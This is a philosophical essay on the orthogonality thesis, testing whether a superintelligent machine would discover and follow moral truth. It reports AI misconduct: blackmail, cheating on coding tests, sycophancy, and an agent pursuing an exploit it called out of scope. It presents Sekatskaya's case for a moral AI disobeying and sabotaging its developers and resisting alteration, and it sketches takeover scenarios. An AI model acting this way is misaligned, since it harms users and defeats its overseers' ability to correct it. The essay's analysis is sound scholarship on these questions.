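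When we call the hungry rat or Hortense irrational, we predict that they will fail at something they are trying to do, and that people could take advantage of the failure. The rat would lose its money to the trader, and Hortense has to pay the thugs. If Tom calls a machine irrational only because paperclips aren't worth wanting, he predicts no failure of this kind, and he is using "irrational" to mean "bad", as he used "stupid" in his first argument.

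E. J. Bond made a similar complaint, in a passage that Kornai quotes, that Gewirth "would turn wickedness into a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai replies that this is the whole point. His reply is fair because Gewirth, unlike Tom, offers a derivation of the incompetence, starting from a description of action that contains no moral terms. If the derivation worked, it would be a remarkable discovery about agents.

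Miller and colleagues ask readers to imagine a paperclip machine that is about to use their atoms but will first let them argue for their lives. If you point out an error in its arithmetic, the machine will correct it. If you tell it that its goal is irrational, it will work out whether giving up the goal would lead to more paperclips, find that it wouldn't, and carry on.

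## The claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and follow moral truth

Tom has one more reason to think that the paperclip machine would change its mind. Perhaps killing people for paperclips is wrong in the same way that 7 + 5 = 13 is wrong, and a machine clever enough to outwit every government would work this out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it odd that the machine in the story masters human moral philosophy to deceive people better but never uses it to question its own goal. He accepts that this could happen but denies that it is trivial.

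Tom's argument needs five premises, and Maya can doubt each of them separately. Suppose she gives each one a credence, which is the probability she assigns to it if the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Credence | Probability that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths, whatever anyone thinks or wants | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| A sufficiently intelligent machine would find them | 0.9 | 0.54 |
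| Knowing them would give it some motivation to act on them | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| That motivation would outweigh its other goals | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| What morality requires is safe for human beings | 0.7 | 0.11 |

These numbers are illustrative. Maya thinks four of the five premises are more likely than not, yet her estimate of the chance that moral truth will protect her is only about 11%. Doubling her credence that moral knowledge motivates would raise it to 21%. To reach 90%, she would need a credence of about 0.98 in every premise. The machine might also be safe for some other reason, such as good training, so her probability of disaster need not be 89%.

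### Finding moral truths

Moral realists often compare ethics with mathematics. Nobody can see or weigh the number 7, but 7 is prime, and it would still be prime if everyone forgot it. They also point out that some moral judgments, such as that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, seem more certain than any philosophical argument against them. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% towards anti-realism.

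The best-known denial that objective values exist comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that they would be unlike anything else in the universe. He also thought that differences in how people live explain their moral disagreements better than faulty perception of moral facts does. He suggested, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

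If there are moral truths, it seems natural that a superintelligent machine would find them. In an online debate about the orthogonality thesis, one moral realist argued that a machine capable of taking over the world would certainly know calculus, and would know that there can't be a married bachelor. Nobody learns these things by observation, so it would be strange if the machine failed to understand only morality. Similarly, we wouldn't expect a good general reasoner to understand everything except that evolution happened, though we can imagine one that did.

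A critic in the same debate compared sets of beliefs to points on a giant spider's web with many centres, each a perfectly coherent set. In this picture, reasoning moves a thinker towards greater coherence, but nothing distinguishes the true centre from the others. A machine that starts from "suffering is bad" and one that starts from "paperclips are good" could both reason flawlessly and reach very different beliefs. The realist replied that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as making existing beliefs more coherent. This happens in mathematics, but mathematicians can check one another's proofs, and nobody has found a comparable way to check a moral insight.

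Sharon Street argues that evolution shaped people's moral feelings because they helped our ancestors have surviving children, and would have done so whether or not the feelings were accurate. Moral realists therefore have to explain why these feelings would match the moral truth. A machine that learned ethics from human writing would start with the same feelings as its evidence, so it might only reproduce our mistakes more precisely.

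A machine that felt nothing might also fail to understand what is bad about pain. The realist thought that it would try to become conscious to find out, much as people would try a new experience if many aliens recommended it. This is plausible for a curious machine, but the paperclip machine would first check whether the experience would help it make paperclips. Maya's credence of 0.9 is generous to Tom.

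### Being moved by what one knows

Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right must have some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from something else, such as sympathy or a desire to be good, which a person might lack.

Michael Smith, a leading internalist, starts from the observation that a good person's motives tend to change when her moral judgments do. Suppose that a woman plans to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the other. If she is a good person, she will normally want to switch her vote. An externalist can explain this by saying that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right, which produces the new motive. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people. A good mother, for example, cares about her children directly, not only because she has learned that it is her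 duty.

Smith may be right about good people, but the machine might not be good. He also claims only that moral judgments motivate people who are practically rational, since a badly depressed person may see what she ought to do and feel no urge to do it. On his view, a machine that made moral judgments but wasn't motivated by them would be practically irrational, but it could still be excellent at planning.

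Externalists often appeal to the amoralist, an imagined person who agrees that stealing is wrong but doesn't care. Internalists reply that he doesn't really judge stealing to be wrong, and only means that other people call it wrong. Smith compares him to a person blind from birth who names colours correctly with the help of a device but arguably lacks the concept of red. This disagreement doesn't matter for Maya's purposes, because both sides expect the amoralist to steal and differ only on how to describe his state of mind.

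Psychopaths look like real amoralists, but the evidence about what they understand is mixed. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair found that imprisoned psychopaths were worse than other prisoners at distinguishing moral rules, such as the one against hitting people, from conventions, such as the one against talking in class. But in 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list were moral violations, which gave them less reason to call everything wrong. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well they sorted the acts. If psychopaths understand morality, they are a serious problem for a simple form of internalism. If they don't, then some people can understand others well enough to swindle them without understanding morality.

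The realist in the online debate replied that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, but that it takes a difficult argument to see that other people's suffering matters just as much, and willpower to act on it. A fully rational machine, the realist claimed, would manage both. But "fully rational" could mean procedurally rational, which is weighing evidence properly and avoiding contradictions, or substantively rational, which also requires caring about what is worth caring about. The realist had used Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and a critic pointed out that Parfit himself thought someone could be rational in the first sense without being rational in the second. More intelligence wouldn't make the man care about that pain. Someone can therefore believe in moral truths, think it irrational to ignore them, and still accept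 the orthogonality thesis.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly separates discovering moral principles from following them. Lu proposes that an AI system would have an ethics of its own only if it could work out moral principles, intended to do what they require, and could revise them when they conflicted. By this standard, a system that reasoned very well about ethics but did not intend to act on its conclusions would lack an ethics of its own.

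Tom could say that a machine that isn't moved by a moral truth hasn't really grasped it. Grasping a moral truth would then motivate the machine by definition, but it would also be harder to do. The machine would have to both work out the truth and be moved by it, and Maya's credence in that is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The calculation becomes 0.6 × 0.36 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.7, which is still about 0.11. A machine that hadn't "really" grasped morality could still write an excellent ethics textbook and use it to predict which of its plans would horrify people.

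### Outweighing other goals

Even if moral knowledge always provides some motivation, as internalism holds, it might not provide enough to determine what someone does. A man may sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong, feel guilty, and still order the steak. Suppose that recognising the wrongness of killing gives the paperclip machine a motive of strength 5 to spare a town, while the paperclips it could make there give it a motive of strength 50. The machine would destroy the town, even though it has the moral motivation that internalism requires.

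Tom can reply that the man orders the steak out of weakness, which a perfectly rational machine wouldn't have. Many philosophers also think that moral reasons override all others, so that anyone who weighed them correctly would act on them. People sometimes reason their way out of strong instincts, including disgust at harmless things. But weakness means failing to do what one thinks best overall. If the machine thinks that sparing the town would be morally right but that making paperclips is more important, it isn't weak when it makes the paperclips. Tom has to show that the machine would be mistaken about what is important, and that a superb planner would discover the mistake.

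Bostrom anticipated much of this in *The Superintelligent Will*. As Armstrong notes, he argued that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that reason alone can't motivate. If Hume was wrong and beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine could still have a standing desire strong enough to override them. Bostrom also considered the view most favourable to Tom, on which anyone who fully comprehends the moral facts must be motivated to follow them. He said the thesis could be true even then, because a machine might be flawless at choosing means to its ends but lack some faculty that full comprehension requires. Such a machine could be dangerous however Tom defines "comprehend".

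This shows only that such a machine is possible. The realist in the online debate had attacked the thesis as a prediction about what training would produce, and gave it only about a 50% chance of being true. The realist still put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 8%, and warned against complacency because the philosophical assumptions were controversial.

### What morality might ask of the machine

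Almost every moral tradition condemns killing innocent people, so it would be surprising if the true morality required a machine to wipe out humanity. But some serious moral theories could require it. Suppose the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness. Eight billion people with an average happiness of 5 have a total happiness of 40 billion. If a machine could use the same resources to run 8 trillion digital minds with an average happiness of 6, the total would be 48 trillion, and under this theory the machine should replace us with them. The realist didn't consider this a big risk, but accepted that if it were objectively good to kill us, we should be killed. Maya might agree with that and still want to be warned before the machine is switched on.

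In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) sets out a different worry that developers have. She discusses "natural alignment", her name for the possibility that an AI system shares people's values without anyone forcing it to. She argues that if moral truths are like mathematical ones, humans and machines have a decent chance of discovering the same ones, though she doesn't call this certain. But she also says that recognising an obligation is different from being compelled to fulfil it, because a free agent can always break a moral law, unlike a law of physics.

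A machine that followed the moral law would do so even against its designers' wishes, and Sekatskaya says it would have a duty to disobey instructions that conflicted with what it had found to be right. Suppose a food company asks such a machine to run its slaughterhouses, and the machine has discovered that killing animals for food is wrong. It would refuse, and might sabotage the slaughterhouses already running. The machine would then be aligned with what is good but not with what its developers intended. People who say that a truly intelligent machine would be "aligned" often want both, but this argument could establish at most the first.

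Sekatskaya also describes a kind of natural alignment that doesn't need moral truths. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both have to swim fast. Intelligent social beings may likewise arrive at similar rules, such as not killing members of their own group, because they have to cooperate. Maya should count this as a separate reason for hope, outside her 11%. But this kind of alignment lasts only while machines need to cooperate with people. Sekatskaya herself asks why a machine that no longer needed to, and could rewrite itself, would keep its concern for humans.

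She answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. Evolution may be the only reason we care about babies, and the pill would remove that feeling without any bad consequences for ourselves. We would still refuse it, even if offered a reward. In the same way, a machine that wholeheartedly identified with its concern for people would choose not to delete that concern.

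This argument is convincing for agents that already care. But a machine built to make paperclips would refuse a pill that would make it kind, for the same reason it would refuse to switch to making thumbtacks. A machine's safety therefore still depends on the values it starts with.

Sekatskaya thinks that a machine would identify with human values only if people recognised it as an agent with rights, including the right not to be altered without its consent. She argues that the threat of retraining teaches systems to fake agreement. She may be right, but developers who granted this right to a machine with slightly wrong values would give up their best means of correcting those values.

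### Armstrong's challenge

Armstrong avoids the dispute about moral realism because no experiment can currently settle it. He asks instead what would have to happen in the world if every superintelligence people could build ended up with the same morality. He says nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to fire because people will die, and he wonders whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently.

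Suppose a ruthless government wants a superintelligent weapon and has heard that very intelligent machines become moral. To prevent this, it will train the machine to ignore ethics, test it for signs of conscience and start again whenever it finds any. If Tom is right, every such attempt must fail, even if the engineers know exactly what they are trying to prevent.

Armstrong also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone carried out a plan. Engineers could connect it to a much less capable machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The simpler machine would ask which of its plans would lead to the most paperclips and carry it out. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. Tom might say that the Oracle would see what its answers were for and refuse to give them, but he would then have to claim that nobody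 could ever build a machine that just answers questions, even though any superintelligence must be able to answer such questions for itself in order to plan.

These examples are strong evidence against a guarantee. They are much weaker evidence about what will happen when well-meaning developers try to build a good machine, which is what Aaronson's doubts are mostly about. He thinks it would be hard to regard education as a means of moral improvement if intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice. He also says the professors who became Nazis were mostly second-rate and resented their better colleagues, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. Armstrong's list of scientists with terrible records includes Philipp Lenard, who won a Nobel Prize and became a fervent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's germ warfare experiments on prisoners. If Aaronson is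 right about the average professor, learning and decency are correlated, but Lenard's case is enough to show that learning doesn't guarantee decency.

A commenter in the online debate explained how education could improve people even if the orthogonality thesis is true. A child who learns that stealing hurts its victims may stop stealing because the child already cares about other people, while a psychopath who learns the same thing only gains knowledge about victims. Similarly, an unintelligent paperclip machine taught by an intelligent one would get better at making paperclips.

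### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known critics of Tom's conclusion, used to believe it. In the late 1990s he thought that any superintelligence would understand what was right better than people could, and would automatically do it, so he wanted to build one as soon as possible. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he described an argument for this view that he had been proud of at the time. He had reasoned that a superintelligence would discover the meaning of life and act on it if there was one, and that if there wasn't, nothing anyone did would matter, so we could leave that case out of our plans.

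The realist in the online debate, who gave moral realism a credence of 85%, similarly argued that if realism is false, it isn't bad that everyone dies, so we should perhaps act as if realism were true. The realist gave this argument a 50% chance of being right, added half of the remaining 15%, and arrived at 92.5%. But a reason to act as if there were moral truths doesn't make it more likely that there are any for a machine to find. As one commenter pointed out, someone who denies moral realism can still care whether everyone dies, since people can love their children without an objective moral reason to.

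Yudkowsky started working on how to give a machine values as a precaution, in case there was no moral truth for it to find. The technical work gradually changed his mind. He came to think of an AI as a physical process that steers the world towards whatever outcomes its design specifies, and he could find nothing in such a process that would make it check whether its actions were right. He also decided that he had confused an act being right with the existence of an argument for it that would persuade every possible mind. For any argument that persuades one mind, he reasoned, somebody could in principle build another mind that it doesn't persuade. He still thinks that some things are right and others wrong, but that a superintelligence could know that killing people is wrong and kill them anyway.

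His change of mind isn't evidence in itself, since clever people also change their minds in the other direction. But it illustrates what happens when someone who holds Tom's view has to say which part of the machine will do the caring.

### Musk's truth-seeking machine

Elon Musk has proposed an argument similar to Tom's that doesn't require moral truths. When he launched the company xAI in 2023, he said that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that it would try to understand the universe and would keep people around because humanity is more interesting than its absence. He preferred this to programming a morality into the machine, because then "you have to ask whose morality".

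Musk gave a fuller version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist, be curious and avoid fooling itself, since a rocket designed on false beliefs will blow up. He argued that it would also want to see how humanity develops. If it wiped people out, it would gain a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and lose everything it could have learned from humans. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that Nazi and Soviet physicists had made real discoveries, so being truthful about physics doesn't make someone safe to trust with power. Musk replied that scientists stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may excuse some of them, but their discoveries were just as useful to the governments they worked for. When Patel asked why a truth-seeking AI would care about people, Musk said, "These things are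 only probabilities, they're not certainties."

Musk's argument is less open to philosophical objections than Tom's because the machine doesn't need to find its goal by reasoning; its makers would give it curiosity as a goal. He therefore needs to claim only that developers can make a machine curious in the right way and that such a machine would be good for people. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes both claims in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

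Alexander argues that a machine's curiosity might not be good for us. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. Scientists have also built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. A curious machine might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also scan everybody, get rid of the originals, and study simulations that need fewer resources. Patel made a similar point when he asked why people would be more interesting than whatever else the machine could make from the same atoms.

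Alexander also objects that nobody could be sure they had trained the right kind of curiosity. Suppose developers reward a machine whenever it explores, and it uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may want to understand interesting things, or it may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Either goal would lead it to explore during training. A powerful machine with the second goal might decide to empty the solar system, because it is easier to know everything about an empty one.

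A machine can also value truth only because it is useful. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, distinguishes this from the curiosity of a child who loves dinosaurs. The paperclip machine would rigorously seek the truth about steel, and testing its designs against reality, as Musk recommends, would make it better at making paperclips.

xAI's own chatbot, Grok, has shown how hard it is to train even a modest version of the plan. As Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recount in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. They conclude that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. The episode doesn't show that a truly truth-seeking machine would be dangerous, since Grok was plainly not seeking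 the truth. It does show that asking for truthfulness is a long way from getting it.

Musk has kept to the main idea since then. In July 2026 he told The Economist, in *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), that the most important thing for AI safety is for AI to be as truth-seeking and curious as possible. He repeated this in October to his biographer Walter Isaacson, in an interview that appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He also warned Isaacson against training a model to accept two contradictory claims. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take its crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. It tries to satisfy both orders by killing the crew and delivering their bodies. Musk's lesson is that people should never make an AI lie. But HAL reasoned well enough, because its plan would have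 satisfied both orders, and neither order required it to keep the crew alive.

By December, Musk had also suggested a goal with more moral content. According to an interview summary in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he wants AI to absorb the value of freedom, and its objective could be to maximise all humans' total freedom of action. This goal involves people more directly than curiosity does, but it also brings back the question he had hoped to avoid in 2023. Total freedom can rise while some people lose all of theirs, so if locking up a million people would make the other eight billion slightly freer, somebody has to decide whether the machine should do it.

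## Whether the case for AI risk relies on definitions of its own

Tom could reply that Maya's side does the same thing. People who warn about AI constantly use the word "intelligence", and critics have accused them of changing its meaning partway through the argument, picking a definition that suits them, and holding a theory that no observation could refute. Even if all these charges were true, Tom's argument would still fail, but Maya's might fail too.

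### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

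They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. If they are right, the argument has the same fault as Tom's.

Müller and Cannon also doubt that either meaning of intelligence could serve throughout the argument. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has plenty of instrumental intelligence but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, an improved version would have to work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. In stories about AI risk, the machine can work these things out, but apparently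 not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can recognize that the off switch is relevant can't also recognize that its goal is worth questioning.

They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may realise that she should lose a battle to win the war. But the general never questions the war itself. She changes her mind about battles because she wants to win the war, and a general fighting for a monstrous cause could do that just as well. Likewise, a machine whose goal is to win at Go can notice that banks and off switches are relevant to that goal without questioning it.

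One reader of the paper made a similar point with a thought experiment. Suppose kidnappers have locked everyone you love in secret prisons and put you in a simulated world full of lifelike characters who are not conscious. If white wins a certain game of Go in that world, the kidnappers will free your loved ones. If black wins, they will torture them all forever. You would bribe the character playing black to lose without hesitation. You would understand that winning by superior play is more honourable, but saving the people you love would matter more to you.

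### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon list four things that a defender of the risk argument might say about a generally intelligent machine, and object that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Olle Häggström, a mathematician and one of Miller's co-authors, answers all four. This is how Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, deals with them:

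- *The machine can't reflect on its goals.* He rejects this, because a superintelligent machine can by definition do any thinking that people can.
- *It can, but it wouldn't.* It would think a great deal about its instrumental goals, the ones it pursues as a means to something else. He considers it an open question how often it would think about its final goal, and says the answer may depend on the design.
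- *It would reflect, but it would never revise its goal.* He thinks this is nearly right, for the reason he gave with Miller: the machine would judge any new goal by its present one. The exceptions are bargains, such as agreeing to protect ecosystems in return for a mountain of 10^17 paperclips.
- *It would revise its goal but not act on the new one.* He rejects this too, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

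The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason had never really been a paperclip maximiser, and that its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This is uncomfortably close to "No true Scotsman", because it excludes any machine that gives up the goal by definition. Häggström later conceded that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

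Häggström does better on which thoughts a machine can have. He says that a superintelligent machine could consider any claim that people can, but that being clever also means not believing false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means games of Go won, it is false that killing everyone has negative utility when the number of games won stays the same. The machine could still know that people consider killing wrong. Another reader of Müller and Cannon's paper pointed out that the orthogonality thesis says any level of intelligence can go with any *goals*, not with any beliefs about ethics.

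Häggström's Go example defines utility by the machine's own goal, and he admits that the example would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and obey. He doubts that such truths exist but can't rule them out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the probability of disaster without reducing it to zero. He estimates that probability at around 10% for the next hundred years.

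Müller and Cannon have still found a gap in the risk argument. The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish that a machine that thinks hard about its goal will keep it, so the argument needs that as a separate premise. But they haven't shown that the premise is false, or that a machine that changed its goal would choose one that is good for people. They even see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though extinction might not involve harming anyone. They also grant that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

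### "General wisdom"

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses people at nearly everything, including "general wisdom and social skills". He used almost the same words in 2003, in a paper that also describes a machine that wants only to make paperclips. When people call someone wise, they usually mean partly that she knows what is worth wanting. A machine wiser than any human should therefore know better than to want only paperclips, so Bostrom's definition seems to rule out his own example.

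Bostrom evidently meant something narrower. In the 2003 paper he says that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions better than people, so far as reasoning and evidence can answer them, but that its designers would still have to choose its motivations. He treats moral thinking as a skill that a machine can have without being motivated to act morally. "Wisdom" was a bad name for this skill, and the definition in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, uses "cognitive performance" instead.

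The case for AI risk doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". A machine that beat everyone at science, persuasion and planning would be no less dangerous if it gave terrible advice about how to live. One reader of Bostrom's book went further and said that systems with large gaps in their abilities could still be extremely dangerous, so "human-level intelligence" is only a rough guide to which abilities should worry us.

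A more troublesome ambiguity concerns how those abilities fit together. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from December 2018, finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book and rates how plausible four parts of his argument are under each:

| Part of the argument | Ability at nearly all human mental tasks | A single quantity like IQ | Skill at prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
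| The machine improves itself very fast | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains every "superpower", such as hacking and persuasion | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd goal | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It doesn't change its goal | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four likely. These ratings are one critic's judgments, and some are doubtful. A commenter replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once, so rapid improvement doesn't require a single quantity. The commenter also pointed out that people with a deep grasp of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and great social skills have sometimes wanted terrible things. But the essay is right that a superb planner won't automatically be a superb hacker. Anyone who claims that it will be should offer evidence that the two abilities go together.

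### Loosemore's complaint

Loosemore accuses Legg and Hutter of trying to "legislate away" the ordinary meaning of intelligence. He thinks a definition should start from what seven billion human beings already do. He says scientists may replace an everyday definition with a stricter one only if the new one clarifies the old one. He thinks Legg and Hutter's definition merely lets people call the dopamine nanny intelligent. He expects such a machine to "blow a logical fuse" when it notices, on its first day, that it is treating its fallible reasoning as infallible.

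Loosemore's rule is a good one, and Legg and Hutter's formula does depart from ordinary usage in places. For instance, it gives an agent a lower score for refusing to turn a town into paperclips. But if the nanny broke down on its first day, it would collect very little reward in most environments and get a very low score under the formula. Loosemore has to show that the nanny would break down, whichever definition of intelligence is used.

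Maya can't use the formula as evidence that anyone could build the nanny, because it defines a high score but doesn't show which machines people will be able to build.

### From "could" to "probably will"

According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly capable machine *could* have almost any goal. Some people who cite the thesis then talk as if capable machines probably *will* have terrible goals. One critic calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone challenged on a bold claim defends a weaker one instead, then returns to the bold claim once the challenge has passed.

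The critic argues that defenders of the case for AI risk fall back on an easily defended claim, that an AI could have nearly any goal, when stronger claims are challenged. One of the stronger claims, that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, is plausible. The other is much bolder. It holds that intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so a friendly AI would be a fluke. Showing that an AI could have nearly any goal supports neither of these claims.

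The word "orthogonal" makes the confusion worse, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". When the critic polled people online about what the thesis implied, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In another poll, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples were tiny, and the wording mattered. Armstrong also writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals an agent could have. He apparently means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a hasty reader could think he means that all combinations are about equally likely.

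The fact that an AI could have many bad goals doesn't show that it will probably have one. People often argue that because most possible goals would be bad for human beings, a machine's goal will almost certainly be bad. But nearly every possible string of 500 characters is gibberish, and most emails still make sense, because the people who write them don't choose characters at random. Developers don't choose goals at random either. They want machines that are useful and don't kill anyone, and they train them accordingly. Finding out how often they fail requires looking at what training does.

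The critic thinks the modest claim is still useful against people who consider it obvious that intelligent machines would be moral. The claim refutes that view, but it doesn't establish how worried people should be about AI.

### Whether anything could count against the theory

The best recent charge that the case for AI risk is unfalsifiable comes from *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), written by the founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if companies keep using methods like today's, their AI systems will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

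Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about how training works should make predictions about existing models, and that otherwise it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand an example of a murderous superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour, because developers repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly. Yet in an online appendix they count bad behaviour as support for their theory. Their examples include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a period in which ChatGPT flattered its users excessively.

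Under probability theory, if failing a test makes it more likely that a model is dangerous, passing must make it less likely. Suppose Maya thinks a model is equally likely to have dangerous or decent motives. In her test, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of attempting blackmail and a decent one has a 5% chance. If the model attempts blackmail, her probability that it is dangerous rises from 50% to 80%. If it doesn't, that probability falls to about 46%. The fall is small because even a dangerous model usually passes, and it would be smaller still if the model suspected a test. But if Maya says that a pass changes nothing, or that only a cunning machine would behave so well, she is making Tom's mistake, because no result of the test could count against her view.

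Yudkowsky and Soares stay within this limit in the passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. They write that a chatbot's friendly talk is "just not very much evidence", which leaves room for it to be some evidence. Millions of friendly conversations would be strong evidence only if a model with bad motives would probably have revealed them in some of those conversations.

Barnett and colleagues answer by imagining a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but they rightly say that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. Suppose, though, that the manager had been paying him for every cookie. The cookies would then be poor evidence that he was generous, but anyone who suspected him of poisoning them would still need some other reason. Likewise, discounting an AI's good behaviour isn't a reason to expect it to have murderous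 goals, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate one.

The essay has a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues say that all the bad behaviour on the list is human, not alien, and so supports a "human drives" theory. When Grok called itself "MechaHitler", for example, it was imitating a real person. But human motivations vary so widely that it is hard to think of misbehaviour this theory would rule out. Armstrong's examples include saints, serial killers and self-cannibals. The theory is also not very reassuring. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a single superintelligent human would also be a serious danger, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's.

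Barnett and colleagues also say that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Another commenter replied that the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This could be true, just as a bridge that will collapse under 100 lorries may hold 10. But it makes the theory hard to check, and people should be wary of anyone who is very confident in a theory like that.

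Some people who fear AI have named observations that would change their minds. One wrote that they would put the probability of doom below 1% if an AI could write non-trivial papers in physics and mathematics and humanity survived the next six months. AI systems already write such papers in mathematics, so this person may soon have to decide whether the condition has been met. Someone else thought the test was too generous, because surviving for six months would rule out only the fastest disasters.

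Whether a prediction is testable also depends on who disputes it. In one commenter's example, a fire threatens a dog. People who say the dog will die can soon test their prediction against anyone who expects the fire to go out. But if someone else expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive, neither side has an early test against the other. Similarly, people who predicted powerful AI agents took a risk against those who thought such agents were far off, but not against optimists who also expected them. A critic objected that some theories are worse than others regardless of the opponent, because a theory that allows the sky to be any colour can never be wrong.

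### Harm that nobody intended

Maya also has to be careful with the word "misaligned". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe an intention directly. "Intention" can refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or whatever the user would have endorsed. Unless people specify the relevant intention beforehand, they can call almost any harmful result "unintended" afterwards. They would then be using "misaligned" for everything that goes wrong, as Tom did with "unintelligent".

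Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, this would have been just what its makers wanted. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, someone who judged only by results would have to call the system misaligned. He prefers to judge an action by what people could have known at the time, as negligence law does.

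The same rule applies to the engineers who counted 10 misaligned systems out of 100. Suppose they asked one system to cut the electricity bill, and it turned off the heating in an empty warehouse, where the pipes froze and burst. If their instructions put avoiding damage ahead of saving money, and the system foresaw the burst pipes, it was misaligned. If neither they nor the system had thought about the pipes, it made a mistake. The damage is the same in both cases, so the engineers can't tell from it which happened.

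Real cases are sometimes clearer than this. Großmann mentions a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, called it a "misalignment incident". One of the AI agents had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The agent's own words showed that it was going against the intention, so nobody had to reconstruct that intention afterwards.

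### The risk argument in terms of abilities

Maya can apply the substitution test to her own argument and leave out "intelligence" altogether:

1. Companies will build a system that is able to do research, write software, make money, persuade people and carry out long plans better than any human organisation.
2. If this system tried to take control, it would be able to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.
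3. A system that is able to do all this could have a goal that would be disastrous for people.
4. Companies' training methods have a substantial chance of giving it such a goal without anyone finding out in time.
5. Even if it is able to question that goal, there is a substantial chance that it will keep it and act on it.
6. So there is a substantial chance of disaster.

None of the premises is true by definition. One premise, that a capable system *could* have a disastrous goal, is the orthogonality thesis, which Maya can defend largely with thought experiments. The others need evidence about what AI systems can do and how they develop.

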